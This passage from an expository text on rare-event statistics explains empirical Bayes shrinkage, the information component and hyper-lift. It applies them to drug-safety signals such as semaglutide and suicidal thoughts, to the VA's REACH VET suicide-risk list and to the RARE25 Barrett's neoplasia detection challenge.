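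### Learning how much to shrink

The 0.5 is a convention. DuMouchel's method, from *Bayesian data mining in large frequency tables* (1999), instead estimates from the whole database how much each ratio should shrink. It has five steps:

1. Calculate the expected count E for every pair.
2. Assume that each pair has a true ratio λ, and that its observed count varies randomly around λ × E, following a Poisson distribution.
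3. Assume that the true ratios come from a mixture of two gamma distributions. Most pairs belong to an ordinary group with ratios near 1, and a few belong to a strong group with higher ratios.
4. Choose the five parameters of this mixture (two for each group, plus the ordinary group's share) that make the observed counts of all pairs together most likely. The method is called "empirical Bayes" because the prior comes from the data.
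5. Update the prior for each pair with its own count. The result is a range of plausible values for λ.

For each pair, the program then prints the empirical Bayes geometric mean (EBGM), which is a central estimate of λ, and the EB05, which is the value that λ exceeds with 95% probability. *A Nonparametric Bayesian Local-Global Model for Enhanced Adverse Event Signal Detection* (2025) gives an EB05 above 2 as the common threshold for a signal. *Advances in Ontology-Based Mining of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2025) treats a lower bound above 1 as strong evidence.

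Suppose step 4 puts 99% of pairs in an ordinary group with an average ratio of 1 (shape 4, rate 4) and 1% in a strong group with an average ratio of 10 (shape 1, rate 0.1). A pair with an expected count of 0.01 has an 8.3% chance of getting exactly one report if it is in the strong group and a 1% chance if it is in the ordinary group. Pair A's single report therefore raises the probability that it belongs to the strong group from 1% to about 8%. Its EBGM is 1.4 and its EB05 is 0.5. Pair B almost certainly belongs to the strong group, with an EBGM of about 10 and an EB05 of 8.4.

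The FDA uses an extended version of this method for routine screening. In the FDA's data, a pair with a single report and a ratio of 10,000 has an EBGM close to 1. EBGMs above 5 first appear at a ratio of about 10,000 for pairs with two reports, 100 for pairs with ten and 10 for pairs with twenty.

*An Old Look at Empirical Bayes* (2026) objects that the method treats its estimated prior as exactly known and so understates the uncertainty. That error is probably small when five parameters are estimated from more than a million pairs. Tan and colleagues raise a more serious problem. Many pairs have no reports because they are impossible, such as a tablet and an injection-site reaction, and the strong pairs differ widely from one another. Two groups may not describe such data well, so Tan and colleagues recommend checking for excess zeros first.

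### The information component

The Uppsala Monitoring Centre, which manages VigiBase, uses the information component (IC), which Bate and colleagues introduced in 1998. It is the logarithm to base 2 of the lift, after shrinkage, so 0 means as many reports as expected, 1 means twice as many and 2 means four times as many. *Cardiovascular toxicity profiles of immune checkpoint inhibitors with or without angiogenesis inhibitors* gives a short formula for the IC and for the lower end of its 95% interval:

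IC = log₂[(O + 0.5) / (E + 0.5)]

lower end = IC − 3.3 / (O + 0.5)^0.5 − 2 / (O + 0.5)^1.5.

A pair is a signal if the lower end of its IC interval is above zero. Pair A has an IC of 1.56 but a lower end of −2.23, so it is not a signal. Pair B has an IC of 3.26 and a lower end of 2.93, so it is a signal.

Under the formula, a pair needs at least three reports to count as a signal. With two reports, the IC cannot exceed log₂(2.5 / 0.5) = 2.32, however small the expected count, and the formula subtracts 2.59 from it, so the result is always negative. Schoretsanitis and colleagues also set three reports as the minimum for calculating any ratio. Either rule can delay the discovery of a real but very rare side effect until there is a third report.

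### Chance signals among a million pairs

DuMouchel's example had 1,398 drugs and 952 side effects, or 1.33 million pairs, most with one report or none. With that many pairs, chance alone produces many high ratios. The table shows how many of a million unrelated pairs would pass each of three filters if all had the same expected count and their report counts followed a Poisson distribution.

| Expected count | Lift of 2 or more | Lift of 2 or more and at least 3 reports | IC signal |
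|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9,950 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 95,163 | 155 | 155 |
| 1 | 264,241 | 80,301 | 3,660 |
| 10 | 3,454 | 3,454 | 14,278 |

Requiring at least three reports removes nearly all chance signals when the expected count is tiny. It is much less effective at an expected count of 1, where three reports are common and already give a lift of 3. The IC works better there, but at an expected count of 10 it passes more chance signals than a lift threshold of 2, because it requires only 18 reports instead of 20. In general, a filter based on the lower end of a 95% interval passes up to about 2.5% of unrelated pairs, or 25,000 in a million.

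Adding 0.5 to both counts improves the ranking but does not filter the pairs well enough on its own, because all 9,950 pairs in the first row still have a ratio of at least 2.9.

### Rare pairs in a simulated shop

Hahsler and Hornik (2008), in *New Probabilistic Interest Measures for Association Rules*, showed the same problem in retail data. They took a month of purchases from a grocery shop (9,835 baskets with products in 169 categories) and simulated 9,715 baskets in which each category was as common as in the real shop but occurred independently of the others.

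The highest lifts in the simulated data came from pairs of rare products that appeared together in one basket by chance. When Hahsler and Hornik kept only pairs found in more than 0.1% of baskets, 50 rules still had a lift above 2. The rules with the highest lift always had support close to the minimum, so even a small change in the minimum would put different rules at the top.

Their explanation uses two unrelated products that each appear in 1% of 10,000 baskets. The expected number of baskets containing both is 1, but there is a 26% chance of two or more, which would give a lift of at least 2. They propose hyper-lift, which divides the observed count by the 99th percentile of the counts that chance would produce, instead of by the average. In this example the 99th percentile is 4, so hyper-lift exceeds 1 only when at least five baskets contain both products.

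Their second measure, hyper-confidence, is the probability that chance would produce a smaller count than the one observed. They compared the measures on rules of any length with a support of at least 0.1%. All the rules in the simulated data are spurious.

| Filter | Rules from the real shop | Rules from the simulated shop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40,943 | 8,685 |
| Lift above 2 | 27,334 | 180 |
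| Hyper-lift above 1 | 30,083 | 196 |
| Hyper-lift above 2 | 1,563 | 0 |
| Hyper-confidence above 0.9999 | 15,046 | 1 |

Requiring hyper-lift above 1 is only slightly better than requiring lift above 2, since it keeps about 10% more rules from the real shop but also about 9% more spurious ones. The new measures help most when almost no spurious rules are acceptable. Requiring hyper-confidence above 0.9999 keeps 15,046 rules from the real shop and only one spurious rule.

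Neither hyper-lift nor hyper-confidence would suit drug reports by itself. Hyper-lift cannot be calculated when the expected count is about 0.01 or less, because the 99th percentile it divides by is zero. Hyper-confidence measures the strength of the evidence for an association rather than the strength of the association, so in a large database a lift of 1.05 can score close to 1.

Hyper-confidence also needs a correction for the number of tests, as the choice among 359 recession rules did. Hahsler and Hornik tested 19,272 two-product rules from the real shop at a threshold of 0.99, and 3,732 passed. About 193 would pass by chance, which is 5% of the 3,732. After the correction, 652 real-shop rules passed and no simulated rules did.

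### Tests on known problems

Simulations have the advantage that the researcher knows which connections are real. In the simulations that Tan and colleagues describe, newer methods with more flexible priors estimated the strength of connections better than older Bayesian methods, but detected connections only about as well.

Regulators can also test a method on old reports about a product that later proved harmful. The FDA's white paper describes such a test on Sprint Fidelis leads, the wires that connect an implanted defibrillator to the heart. Some leads fractured and caused unnecessary shocks. Traditional methods detected the problem in January 2007, and the manufacturer withdrew the leads that October. When researchers later mined the old reports, they found that a signal could have appeared in March 2006, ten months before traditional methods detected the problem.

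A ten-month gain is valuable for a device implanted in the chest. But the test covers one product, chosen because it was known to be faulty, so it can show that the method detects a fault but not how often it raises false alarms. A fuller test would also run the method on products known to be safe and count the signals.

FDA scientists compared two drugs for an overactive thyroid in children, propylthiouracil and methimazole, which doctors had used interchangeably for more than 60 years. They expected strong signals of severe liver damage for propylthiouracil and found them, but were surprised to find none for methimazole. Because the patients had the same disease, the disease is unlikely to explain the difference.

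### Semaglutide and suicidal thoughts

In July 2023, Iceland's medicines agency flagged several reports of suicidal thoughts and self-harm in people taking Ozempic or Saxenda, a brand of the related drug liraglutide, according to Manalac's *EMA Finds No Link Between GLP-1 Drugs and Suicidal Thoughts, Self-Harm*. Both drugs imitate GLP-1, a gut hormone that affects blood sugar and appetite. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) and the FDA began reviews.

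Schoretsanitis and colleagues searched VigiBase that August. For semaglutide and suicidal thoughts, the ROR was 1.45, with a 95% interval of 1.18 to 1.77, and the IC was 0.53, with a lower bound of 0.19. Both values met the criteria for a signal. None of the other 14 combinations they tested did, including liraglutide and suicidal thoughts. Semaglutide's RORs for suicide attempts and completed suicides were far below 1, at 0.16 and 0.10.

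The signal amounts to 29 reports more than expected, and several things other than the drug's effects could account for them:

- **Depression.** Among reports that also listed an antidepressant, the ROR was 4.45, but this rests on at most 14 semaglutide reports. Without those reports the ROR fell to 1.28 and the lower end of the IC to −0.10, so the signal disappeared.
- **Publicity.** The search covered the first eight weeks after the European review began, and news of a suspected side effect prompts people to report it. Consumers sent in 52 of the 107 semaglutide reports of suicidal thoughts or self-harm.
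- **Off-label use.** About a third of the 107 reports involved possible use outside the approved purposes, and such patients may differ from those in trials.

The lift also depends on the other reports about the same drug. If patients had sent in another 30,527 reports of nausea from semaglutide, the expected number of reports of suicidal thoughts would have doubled and the lift would have fallen from 1.44 to 0.72, even though the same number of patients had suicidal thoughts. So a lift below 1 is not evidence that a drug is safe.

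The ROR depends even more on which drugs are used for comparison. VigiBase includes psychiatric drugs, whose users often report suicidal thoughts, which raises the expected count. Semaglutide had an ROR of 1.45 compared with the whole database, but 3.86 compared with metformin, another diabetes drug. *Glucagon-like Peptide-1 Receptor Agonists and Suicidal Ideation* found that European reports for semaglutide were about twice as likely to involve suicidal events as those for the related drug dulaglutide (ROR 2.05), but about half as likely as those for liraglutide (0.51).

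Small counts add to the disagreement between studies. In US reports, *Comparative pharmacovigilance analysis of suicidality-related adverse events* found no signal for semaglutide but an ROR of 18.1 for liraglutide and completed suicide. Schoretsanitis and colleagues found an ROR of 0.18 for liraglutide and the same outcome. The databases differ, and the comparison drugs may too, but the interval around the US figure runs from 7 to 47, which is compatible with as few as five reports.

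In April 2024 the EMA's safety committee concluded that the evidence did not support a causal link, according to *Meeting highlights from the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC) 8-11 April 2024* (2024). The committee drew partly on two studies of electronic health records, which include patients who had no side effects.

The FDA's investigation took longer because single trials had too few cases. In the liraglutide trials, 9 of 3,384 patients on the drug reported suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2 of 1,941 on placebo. That is 2.6 times the placebo rate, but it is based on only 11 people. The FDA therefore pooled 91 placebo-controlled trials of GLP-1 drugs, with 107,910 patients. It also studied 2.2 million people with type 2 diabetes, comparing self-harm between those who started a GLP-1 drug and those who started another type of diabetes drug. Neither analysis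 showed an increased risk, and in January 2026 the FDA asked manufacturers to remove the warning about suicidal thoughts from the weight-loss drugs Wegovy, Saxenda and Zepbound (FDA, 2026). The drugs had carried the warning since approval because of problems with older weight-loss drugs.

This evidence is much stronger than the reporting ratios, but it is less informative about the people in whom the signal was strongest. The main semaglutide trials for obesity excluded people with recent major depression, and the comparison of 2.2 million people included only patients with diabetes.

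### Grounds for an inquiry

Defenders of these ratios reply that the ratios are only meant to start an inquiry. The EMA defines a safety signal as information suggesting a possible causal link that "warrants further investigation", and the FDA's white paper says that data mining "cannot be used in isolation to establish causality". On this view, the semaglutide signal was useful because it raised a question that regulators could then answer with better data.

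The reply is convincing as long as people use the ratios in that way. Schoretsanitis and colleagues went further. They suggested adding a precaution for patients with psychiatric disorders to semaglutide's package insert and asked authorities to consider a warning about off-label use, although they listed the limits of their data, including that they could not infer causality from it.

False alarms create work even when they only lead to an inquiry. Staff have to read the individual reports, look for other causes and sometimes commission new studies, and they cannot do this for thousands of pairs. The FDA tries to limit false alarms by fixing its rules in advance. Before screening reports on the 2010–11 flu vaccines, its analysts set the threshold and the comparison data. The search found a signal for febrile seizures in young children after the vaccine Fluzone, the first vaccine signal that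 DuMouchel's type of method detected alone.

Regulators can also act on serious harms before an inquiry is conclusive. In November 2026 the FDA required all GLP-1 drugs to carry a warning that they may increase the risk of a rare eye condition that can cause permanent vision loss (FDA, *MedWatch Alert*, 2026). The trial analysis behind the decision included only 15 probable cases (Pharmacy Times, *FDA Requires Class-Wide GLP-1 RA Labeling Changes for Potential NAION Risk*, 2026).

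## Suicide-risk targeting for US veterans

Lift is most useful when staff can act on only a fixed number of people, because it shows how much better their list is than a random list of the same size. Each month, the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) uses a model to identify the roughly 6,000 of its 6 million patients whose risk of suicide appears highest, and clinicians review their care.

### Acting on the top of a list

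In *Lift Up and Act!*, Shmueli (2019) distinguishes three uses of a classifier. A spam filter has to classify every email as it arrives. An emergency department ranks its patients by urgency but eventually treats them all. A company that can afford to send 1,000 letters sends them to the 1,000 customers at the top of its list, so the order of the rest doesn't matter.

Suppose the company's staff can act on k cases, and a list of k cases contains a hits. It then has k − a false alarms, and its misses are the total number of events minus a. One more hit raises precision, recall and lift and lowers both the rule error and the overall error, so all these measures rank two lists of the same length in the same order. They could disagree about Rule A and Rule B, in the example with 50 events, only because one rule raised 10 alarms and the other 100.

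A gains curve extends the comparison to every list length by plotting recall against support, the share of people on the list. A random half of the population contains half of the events on average, so random targeting gives a diagonal line. Lift is the height of the curve divided by the height of the diagonal. In Shmueli's example, the top half of the list contains nearly 80% of the events, a lift of 1.6, and the top tenth has a lift of 4.5.

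The lift curves of two models can cross, since one model may be better at finding the best ten customers and another at finding the next hundred. Models should therefore be compared by their lift at the list length staff can handle. Lift is useful, but machine learning researchers rarely report it. Shmueli cites a survey of the ACM Digital Library, a large computing archive, that found 98 papers with gains or lift charts and 57,310 with other measures such as recall or ROC curves.

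### The monthly list

The VA launched REACH VET (Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment) nationally in 2017. Its model was a logistic regression on 61 variables from health records, including earlier suicide attempts, diagnoses, medication and hospital visits. Once a month it estimated each patient's probability of dying by suicide in the next 30 days.

The model lists the 0.1% of patients at highest risk at each medical facility, according to *Veteran Suicide* (2022), a review by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress. At the seven facilities GAO examined, the June 2021 lists had 16 to 46 names each. A coordinator finds a clinician for each veteran, and the clinician reviews the veteran's treatment and gets in touch to offer more care.

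The VA wanted a model partly because its existing methods missed many patients at risk. McCarthy reports in *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention* that 72% of suicides occurred among patients who had screened negative on a question about suicidal thoughts.

In *Predictive modeling and concentration of the risk of suicide*, McCarthy, Bossarte and colleagues (2015) tested an early version of the model on records that were not used to train it. They give the lift at four list lengths, and the other columns of the table can be calculated from those values.

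| Share of patients flagged | Lift | Recall (support × lift) | Lift among the patients added at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 60 | 0.6% | 60 |
| 0.1% | 30 | 3% | 27 |
| 1% | 12 | 12% | 10 |
| 5% | 5.7 | 28.5% | 4.1 |
| 100% | 1 | 100% | 0.75 |

Patients between the top 1% and the top 5% still have about four times the average risk, and because there are four times as many of them as in the top 1%, they account for more suicides.

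The early version's top 0.1% had a lift of 39, instead of 30, on the records used to train it. Kessler, Hwang and colleagues (2017) reduced its 381 variables to the 61 that the VA adopted, and the smaller model had a recall of 2.2% in the top 0.1%, a lift of 22. The best of several machine learning algorithms they tried put 28.1% of suicides in the top 5%, no better than the early version, and the VA kept the logistic regression.

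### Nineteen times the average risk

In *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration’s REACH VET suicide prediction*, Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk (2025) recalculated the model's scores for five months of 2018 and checked who died by suicide or attempted it within 30 days. The table gives monthly averages.

| | Death by suicide | Attempt or death |
|---|---|---|
| Events among all 6,277,109 patients | 179 | 2,236 |
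| Events among the 6,276 flagged | 3.4 | 325 |
| Lift | 19 | 145 |
| Precision | 0.054% | 5.2% |
| Recall | 1.9% | 14.5% |
| Highest precision possible for a list this long | 2.9% | 36% |

A flagged veteran was 19 times as likely to die by suicide as the average patient, but 98% of the veterans who died were not on the list. This lift of 19 is far below the maximum of 1,000 for a list that covers 0.1% of patients, which would require the list to include every veteran who died. Even then, 97% of its names would be false alarms, because it has 35 times as many names as there were deaths. REACH VET's overall error is about 36 times that of an empty list, but that comparison doesn't help staff who have time for 6,000 people decide whom to call.

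The VA trained the model to predict deaths, but it does much better on attempts. This is probably because its variables include earlier attempts and some people make more than one.

Harris and colleagues looked separately at veterans who had recently been in contact with the criminal justice system. The model flags 1.5% of them, 15 times the share for patients as a whole. Its lift within this group is lower, at about 12, but its recall is higher, at 18%. Both figures are based on about three deaths among flagged veterans over the five months.

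### Compared with which list?

Random selection is a weak baseline, since no hospital would choose patients for suicide prevention at random. Clinicians already flag some records as high-risk, and a model is useful to the extent that it finds people they have missed.

GAO reported that 76% of the 98,814 veterans the model identified between February 2017 and June 2021 had no high-risk flag beforehand. However, officials at all seven facilities said that most of the veterans on their lists were already in care and known to staff. The list changes slowly because the model uses up to two years of records. About 72% of its identifications were repeats, and in an average month fewer than 1,900 of about 6,600 names were new. More than 1,400 veterans appeared on the list more than 20 times.

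The lift of 19 includes all repeats and veterans whom clinicians were already treating intensively. The lift among new names without a high-risk flag, compared with the patients clinicians would have added if given the same number of extra places, would be more informative. Neither GAO nor Harris and colleagues report it.

### The low-precision objection

Belsher and colleagues published the best-known objection to suicide prediction in 2019, in a systematic review of models from five countries. According to *Developing a risk prediction model for death at first suicide attempt*, they found that most models had an overall accuracy of 0.80 or more but a precision of 0.01 or less. Critics argue that such tools have little clinical value and could do more harm than good. One possible harm is alarm fatigue, in which staff stop responding after repeated false alarms.

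Newer models have the same problem. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, a 2025 meta-analysis, found that pooled recall was generally below 50% and the false alarm rate below 10%, with very low precision. In *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025) write that the number of models has grown substantially, but their role in assessing risk is still debated.

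Better algorithms cannot remove the problem of low precision, because precision is lift × base rate. At a base rate of 2.85 deaths per 100,000 patients a month, a precision of 10% would require a lift of about 3,500. A list drawn from a group with a higher base rate, such as patients who have just left a psychiatric hospital, can have higher precision. In *Predicting suicide death among veterans after psychiatric hospitalization using transformer based models*, flagging the 5% of discharged veterans with the highest predicted risk gave a precision of 1.6% over 180 days and captured 45% of the suicides.

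The objection also assumes that a precision below 1% is too low to act on. Ross, Zuromski and colleagues examined that assumption in 2021 in *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients*. They modelled two interventions for US primary care patients and counted an intervention as cost-effective if it gained a year of healthy life for $150,000 or less. *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* lists the precision they found necessary at a 5% false alarm rate.

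| Intervention | Precision needed, suicide attempts | Precision needed, suicide deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Safety planning and telephone calls | 0.8% | 0.07% |
| Cognitive behavioural therapy | 1.7% | 0.2% |

A rough calculation shows how the calls can be worth their cost despite such low figures. They cost $96 per patient a year, according to HealthDay (2021). At a precision of 0.07%, staff contact about 1,430 people for each one who would otherwise die, at a cost of $137,000. If a healthy year is valued at $150,000, the calls need to gain that person about 0.9 healthy years on average. If preventing a death gains 20 healthy years, the calls need to prevent about one in 22 of these deaths. The calculation leaves out the medical and social costs of suicide, which Ross and colleagues included.

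Whether REACH VET passes this test depends on the period. Its precision for deaths over 30 days is 0.054%, slightly too low for the calls. In the VA's follow-up, 84 of 30,288 flagged veterans died by suicide within six months, a precision of 0.28%, which is high enough for either intervention. The six-month figure is fairer to compare with a yearly cost. REACH VET's precision for attempts is well above both requirements even over 30 days.

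The reply shows that low precision alone does not make a model useless. But its estimates of the interventions' effectiveness come from earlier studies, so it cannot show that a particular programme prevents deaths.

### When acting is worth the cost

The reasoning behind these thresholds applies to any alarm. Suppose that acting on an alarm costs C, whether or not the event was coming, and brings a benefit B if it was. If the probability of the event is p, the expected gain is pB − C. Acting is worthwhile when

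p > C / B.

In the tornado example, where a miss was 20 times as bad as a false alarm, C is 1 and B is 21, which gives the same threshold of 1/21. The rule works for individual patients only if the model's probabilities are calibrated.

The same quantities give a score for a whole list. A list with a hits and b false alarms gains aB in total and costs (a + b)C, so its overall gain is a(B − C) − bC. Dividing by B − C, and by the number of observations n, gives the net benefit:

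net benefit = a / n − (b / n) × t / (1 − t), where t = C / B.

Net benefit is the share of people who are hits, minus a penalty for false alarms. The penalty depends on the threshold t. At a t of 0.2%, 499 false alarms cancel one hit.

The next table gives the net benefit per million patients for the 2015 gains curve. It assumes 360 suicides per million patients in a year (the rate in the VA's data at the time), a new list every month and the same benefit from treatment at every level of risk. The values of t are the two precision requirements for deaths from Ross and colleagues.

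| Share flagged | Lift | Suicides among flagged patients | Net benefit, calls (t = 0.07%) | Net benefit, therapy (t = 0.2%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 60 | 2 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| 0.1% | 30 | 11 | 10 | 8.8 |
| 1% | 12 | 43 | 36 | 23 |
| 5% | 5.7 | 103 | 68 | 2.6 |
| 100% | 1 | 360 | −340 | −1,640 |

The list with a lift of 60 has the lowest net benefit of the four short lists for both interventions. For therapy, the list with a lift of 12 has more than ten times the net benefit of that list. The calls are cheap enough to extend to the top 5%, where the lift is only 5.7. Patients between the top 1% and the top 5% have a yearly risk of about 0.15%, which is above the threshold for calls but below the one for therapy.

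So the VA can use lift to choose the model for a list of a given length, but not to choose the length. If it has staff for 0.1% of its patients, it should use the model with the highest lift at 0.1%. The table suggests it should also ask for more staff, at least if calls work as well for veterans as Ross and colleagues assume for primary care patients.

### Whether the programme prevents suicides

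The benefit B is the harm the event would do multiplied by the chance that acting prevents it. If that chance is zero, acting isn't justified however likely the event is, and even a model with perfect precision would be worthless. Lift, precision and recall don't measure that chance.

McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, estimated the programme's effect on 173,313 veterans. A simple comparison of patients before and after they joined the list would mislead, because the model flags people at a bad moment and many would have improved anyway. They therefore used three comparisons:

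1. They compared each patient's six months after entering the list with the six months before.
2. They compared the change in the top 0.1% with the change in the next 0.2% of patients, who got no outreach from the programme.
3. They repeated both steps for 2014–2015, before the programme existed, by applying the model to old records.

The share of flagged veterans with a documented suicide attempt fell by 10 percentage points, and the share in the next tier fell by 4, a difference of 6 points. In 2014–2015, when nobody was acting on the list, the shares fell by 7 and 3 points, a difference of 4. Subtracting this earlier difference leaves 2 points attributable to the programme.

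After adjusting for age and sex, McCarthy and colleagues estimated the reduction at 5 points, with a 95% interval of 3 to 6. The adjustment more than doubled the estimate, which is surprising because the four groups had average ages between 49 and 53 and were all about 93% male. The flagged veterans also had fewer psychiatric admissions and emergency visits, completed more appointments and were more likely to get a new safety plan, a written plan for coping with a crisis. Closer attention may have led staff to record more attempts, in which case the true reduction was larger.

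The evaluation found no effect on deaths. Within six months, 0.28% of flagged veterans died by suicide, compared with 0.25% of the equivalent group before the programme. *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk* (Dent, Cooper and McCarthy, 2025) extended the follow-up to 24 months and 266,246 observations. It reports hazard ratios, which compare death rates. A ratio below 1 would mean that the programme reduced deaths.

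| Follow-up | Hazard ratio for suicide | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.18 | 0.83–1.69 |
| 12 months | 1.25 | 0.94–1.67 |
| 24 months | 0.92 | 0.68–1.24 |

None of these results differs significantly from 1, but they are too imprecise to rule out a useful effect. The 24-month interval includes a reduction of almost a third. Dent and colleagues calculate that detecting a 10% difference over 12 months would take about 1.4 million patients, more than five times as many as they had.

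Even a very effective programme could not change the national figures much with a list this short. If outreach prevented every suicide among flagged veterans for 30 days, it would prevent 3.4 of 179 deaths a month. GAO notes that the VA acknowledges in its own strategy that targeting individuals by risk cannot significantly reduce the overall veteran suicide rate. About three in five veterans who died by suicide in 2019 had not used VA health care in that year or the year before, so they could not have appeared on any such list.

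A successful programme would also make its model look worse. If a call prevents a suicide, the veteran counts as a false alarm, and both precision and lift fall. Harris and colleagues used data from 2018, when the programme was running, but they think the distortion was minimal because the evaluation had found no effect on deaths. An evaluator can avoid the problem by scoring the model on data from before anyone acted on its predictions, as the 2015 test did.

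The VA replaced the model with REACH VET 2.0 in June 2025. According to *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025), the update removes race and ethnicity as risk factors and adds military sexual trauma and intimate partner violence, after criticism that the VA was overlooking women. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients* describes a model with 650 variables, built on data from more than 7 million veterans, that concentrates risk more strongly than the old one. A higher lift at the same list length means clinicians will reach more of the veterans in danger, but whether they prevent more deaths depends on the care they offer.

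The veterans at highest risk may not be the ones outreach helps most. Some already receive the VA's most intensive mental health care, so a further call adds little. One official told GAO that the list included newly diagnosed cancer patients, because they were often in hospital, and that the programme could help them most because they were getting no mental health care. The VA has drawn up a proposal to test this idea by combining the risk score with signs that a veteran is dropping out of treatment.

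## Early cancer detection in Barrett's oesophagus

Barrett's oesophagus is a change in the lining of the lower oesophagus that develops in some people with long-term acid reflux and raises their risk of cancer. Patients have regular endoscopies, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the lining for early neoplasia (high-grade precancerous tissue or early cancer). According to RARE26's *Overview & Goals*, doctors can treat early neoplasia through the endoscope with long-term success rates above 90%, but five-year survival is about 15% once the cancer is advanced.

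Early neoplasia is easy to miss. Doctors take biopsies at regular intervals, but these sample only 4–6% of the affected lining, and *Deep Learning for Image Analysis* reports that current surveillance misses 19% of high-grade precancerous tissue and 24% of cancers. Researchers have therefore trained neural networks to flag suspicious images.

Testing these detectors is difficult because neoplasia typically appears in fewer than 1% of surveillance cases. The VA could test its suicide model on every patient's records, but experts have to label each endoscopic image. At one neoplastic image per 100 others, a test set with 3,000 neoplastic images would need 300,000 others. Developers instead enrich the test set with extra positives, which gives a better estimate of recall but changes precision and lift.

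### The RARE25 challenge

RARE25 was a 2025 competition in which teams built detectors that classify single endoscopic images as neoplastic or not. Eleven teams from seven countries submitted a final detector. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) describes the data and the results.

| | Training set | Full test set | Each resampled test set |
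|---|---|---|---|
| Images without neoplasia | 2,937 | 23,176 | 23,176 |
| Images with neoplasia | 158 | 3,232 | about 232 |
| Base rate | 5.1% | 12.2% | 1.0% |
| Hospitals | 2 | 12 | 12 |

The training images came from routine examinations, and experts labelled them by eye. The organisers took some test images from archives with matching pathology reports, and expert endoscopists collected the rest. Biopsies or removed tissue confirmed the test labels.

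The organisers ranked the detectors by precision at 90% recall. They lowered each detector's threshold until it flagged 90% of the neoplastic images, then measured the share of flagged images that were neoplastic. To imitate real surveillance, they kept all the images without neoplasia and drew neoplastic images at random until there was one for every 100 without neoplasia. They repeated the draw 1,000 times and used the median precision.

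A team from the German Cancer Research Center won with a detector that combines 40 neural networks. Its precision at 90% recall was 32% on the full test set but 3.5% on the resampled sets, where only about one alarm in 29 was correct. No team reached 4% on the resampled sets. The winner's ROC area on the full test set was 0.920. ROC area doesn't show how many false alarms to expect, which is one reason for the dispute over ROC and precision-recall curves.

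When detectors have the same recall, enrichment changes their precision but not their ranking, because the one with fewer false alarms has the higher precision at any base rate. Enrichment can change the ranking by area under the precision-recall curve. The German team had the highest area on the full test set, at 0.822, but a team from the University of Tokyo had the highest on the resampled sets, at 0.532.

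The ranking is still uncertain, because the German team came first in only 60% of the resamples. Each resample has about 232 neoplastic images, so a detector's threshold for 90% recall depends on the 23 or so that it scores lowest. The organisers also set each threshold using the test labels. A hospital would have to choose its threshold beforehand and might not get 90% recall.

A team from the University of York checked its neoplasia detector on a held-out fifth of the training images. The reported scores are consistent with 619 held-out images, 32 of them neoplastic. At its ordinary threshold, the detector found 21 of the 32 with 6 false alarms, and its overall error was 2.75%. At 90% recall, its precision was 8.9%, which implies about 297 false alarms for 29 hits. Finding eight more neoplastic images therefore added about 290 false alarms.

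### Precision at a new base rate

As with the yield curve, recall and the false alarm rate determine the precision at a new base rate p, provided that neither changes:

precision = p × recall / (p × recall + (1 − p) × false alarm rate).

EndoVis' *Endoscopic Vision Challenge 2025* (2025), the design document for RARE25, gives the same formula. The table applies it to a detector with 90% recall and a 5% false alarm rate on 10,000 images.

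| Base rate | Hits | False alarms | Precision | Lift | Lift ceiling | Support | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 95% | 1.9 | 2 | 47.5% | 7.5% |
| 5% | 450 | 475 | 49% | 9.7 | 20 | 9.3% | 5.3% |
| 0.5% | 45 | 498 | 8% | 17 | 200 | 5.4% | 5.0% |

As the event becomes rarer, lift rises and overall error falls, while precision drops from 95% to 8%. The same detector would have high precision and low lift on a balanced test set, but low precision and high lift at a realistic base rate. Precision and lift therefore cannot be compared across datasets with different base rates.

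Dividing the formula by p gives the lift, which is recall / (p × recall + (1 − p) × false alarm rate). As p approaches zero, lift approaches recall divided by the false alarm rate, which is 18 here. So this detector's lift cannot exceed 18 however rare the event becomes, although the dataset's lift ceiling keeps growing.

The conversion also works when a study reports only precision, as long as the threshold stays the same. The winner of RARE25 had a precision of 32% on the full test set, or 2.1 false alarms per hit. That set has 7.2 images without neoplasia for each neoplastic one. A ratio of 100 to 1 would produce 13.9 times as many false alarms per hit, or about 30, which gives a precision of 3.3%. The resampled test set gave 3.5%. The detector's lift rose from 2.6 on the full set to 3.5 on the resampled one, although its precision fell by about nine-tenths.

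These figures also imply that the winner has a false alarm rate of about 27%. A doctor using it at this threshold would get an alarm on more than a quarter of all images. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm each false alarm does, which a net benefit calculation would include.

The base rate also explains much of the gap between the teams' own tests and the final results. Two teams reported precisions of 24% and 25% at 90% recall in cross-validation on the training images. If they measured these precisions at the training set's base rate of 5.1%, the same detectors would have had precisions of 5% to 6% with one neoplastic image per 100 non-neoplastic ones.

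### When the conversion fails

The formula assumes that the detector's recall and false alarm rate are the same in practice as on the test set. This is safe if the developers changed only the proportions, for example by drawing positives and negatives at random from the same hospitals. It fails if the added positives or the negatives differ from those that doctors usually see.

Negatives in a test set are often too easy to classify. In RARE25, an image counted as negative only if it showed no visible lesion and all the patient's biopsies were negative. *Evaluation of an improved computer-aided detection system for Barrett's neoplasia* (Jong, van Eijck van Heslinga et al., 2025) excluded images with ulcers, scars or severe inflammation. Patients in routine surveillance can have any of these conditions, which could cause false alarms.

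Every RARE25 team consistently detected the more advanced neoplasia, but most detectors struggled with very subtle lesions. A test set may contain a larger share of advanced lesions than real surveillance does, and it would then overstate recall.

At a low base rate, precision is more sensitive to errors in the estimated false alarm rate than to errors in the estimated recall. At a base rate of 0.5%, if the true false alarm rate of the detector in the table were 10% instead of 5%, its precision would fall from 8.3% to 4.3%. If its true recall were 75% instead of 90%, its precision would fall only to 7.0%, although it would miss two and a half times as many cancers.

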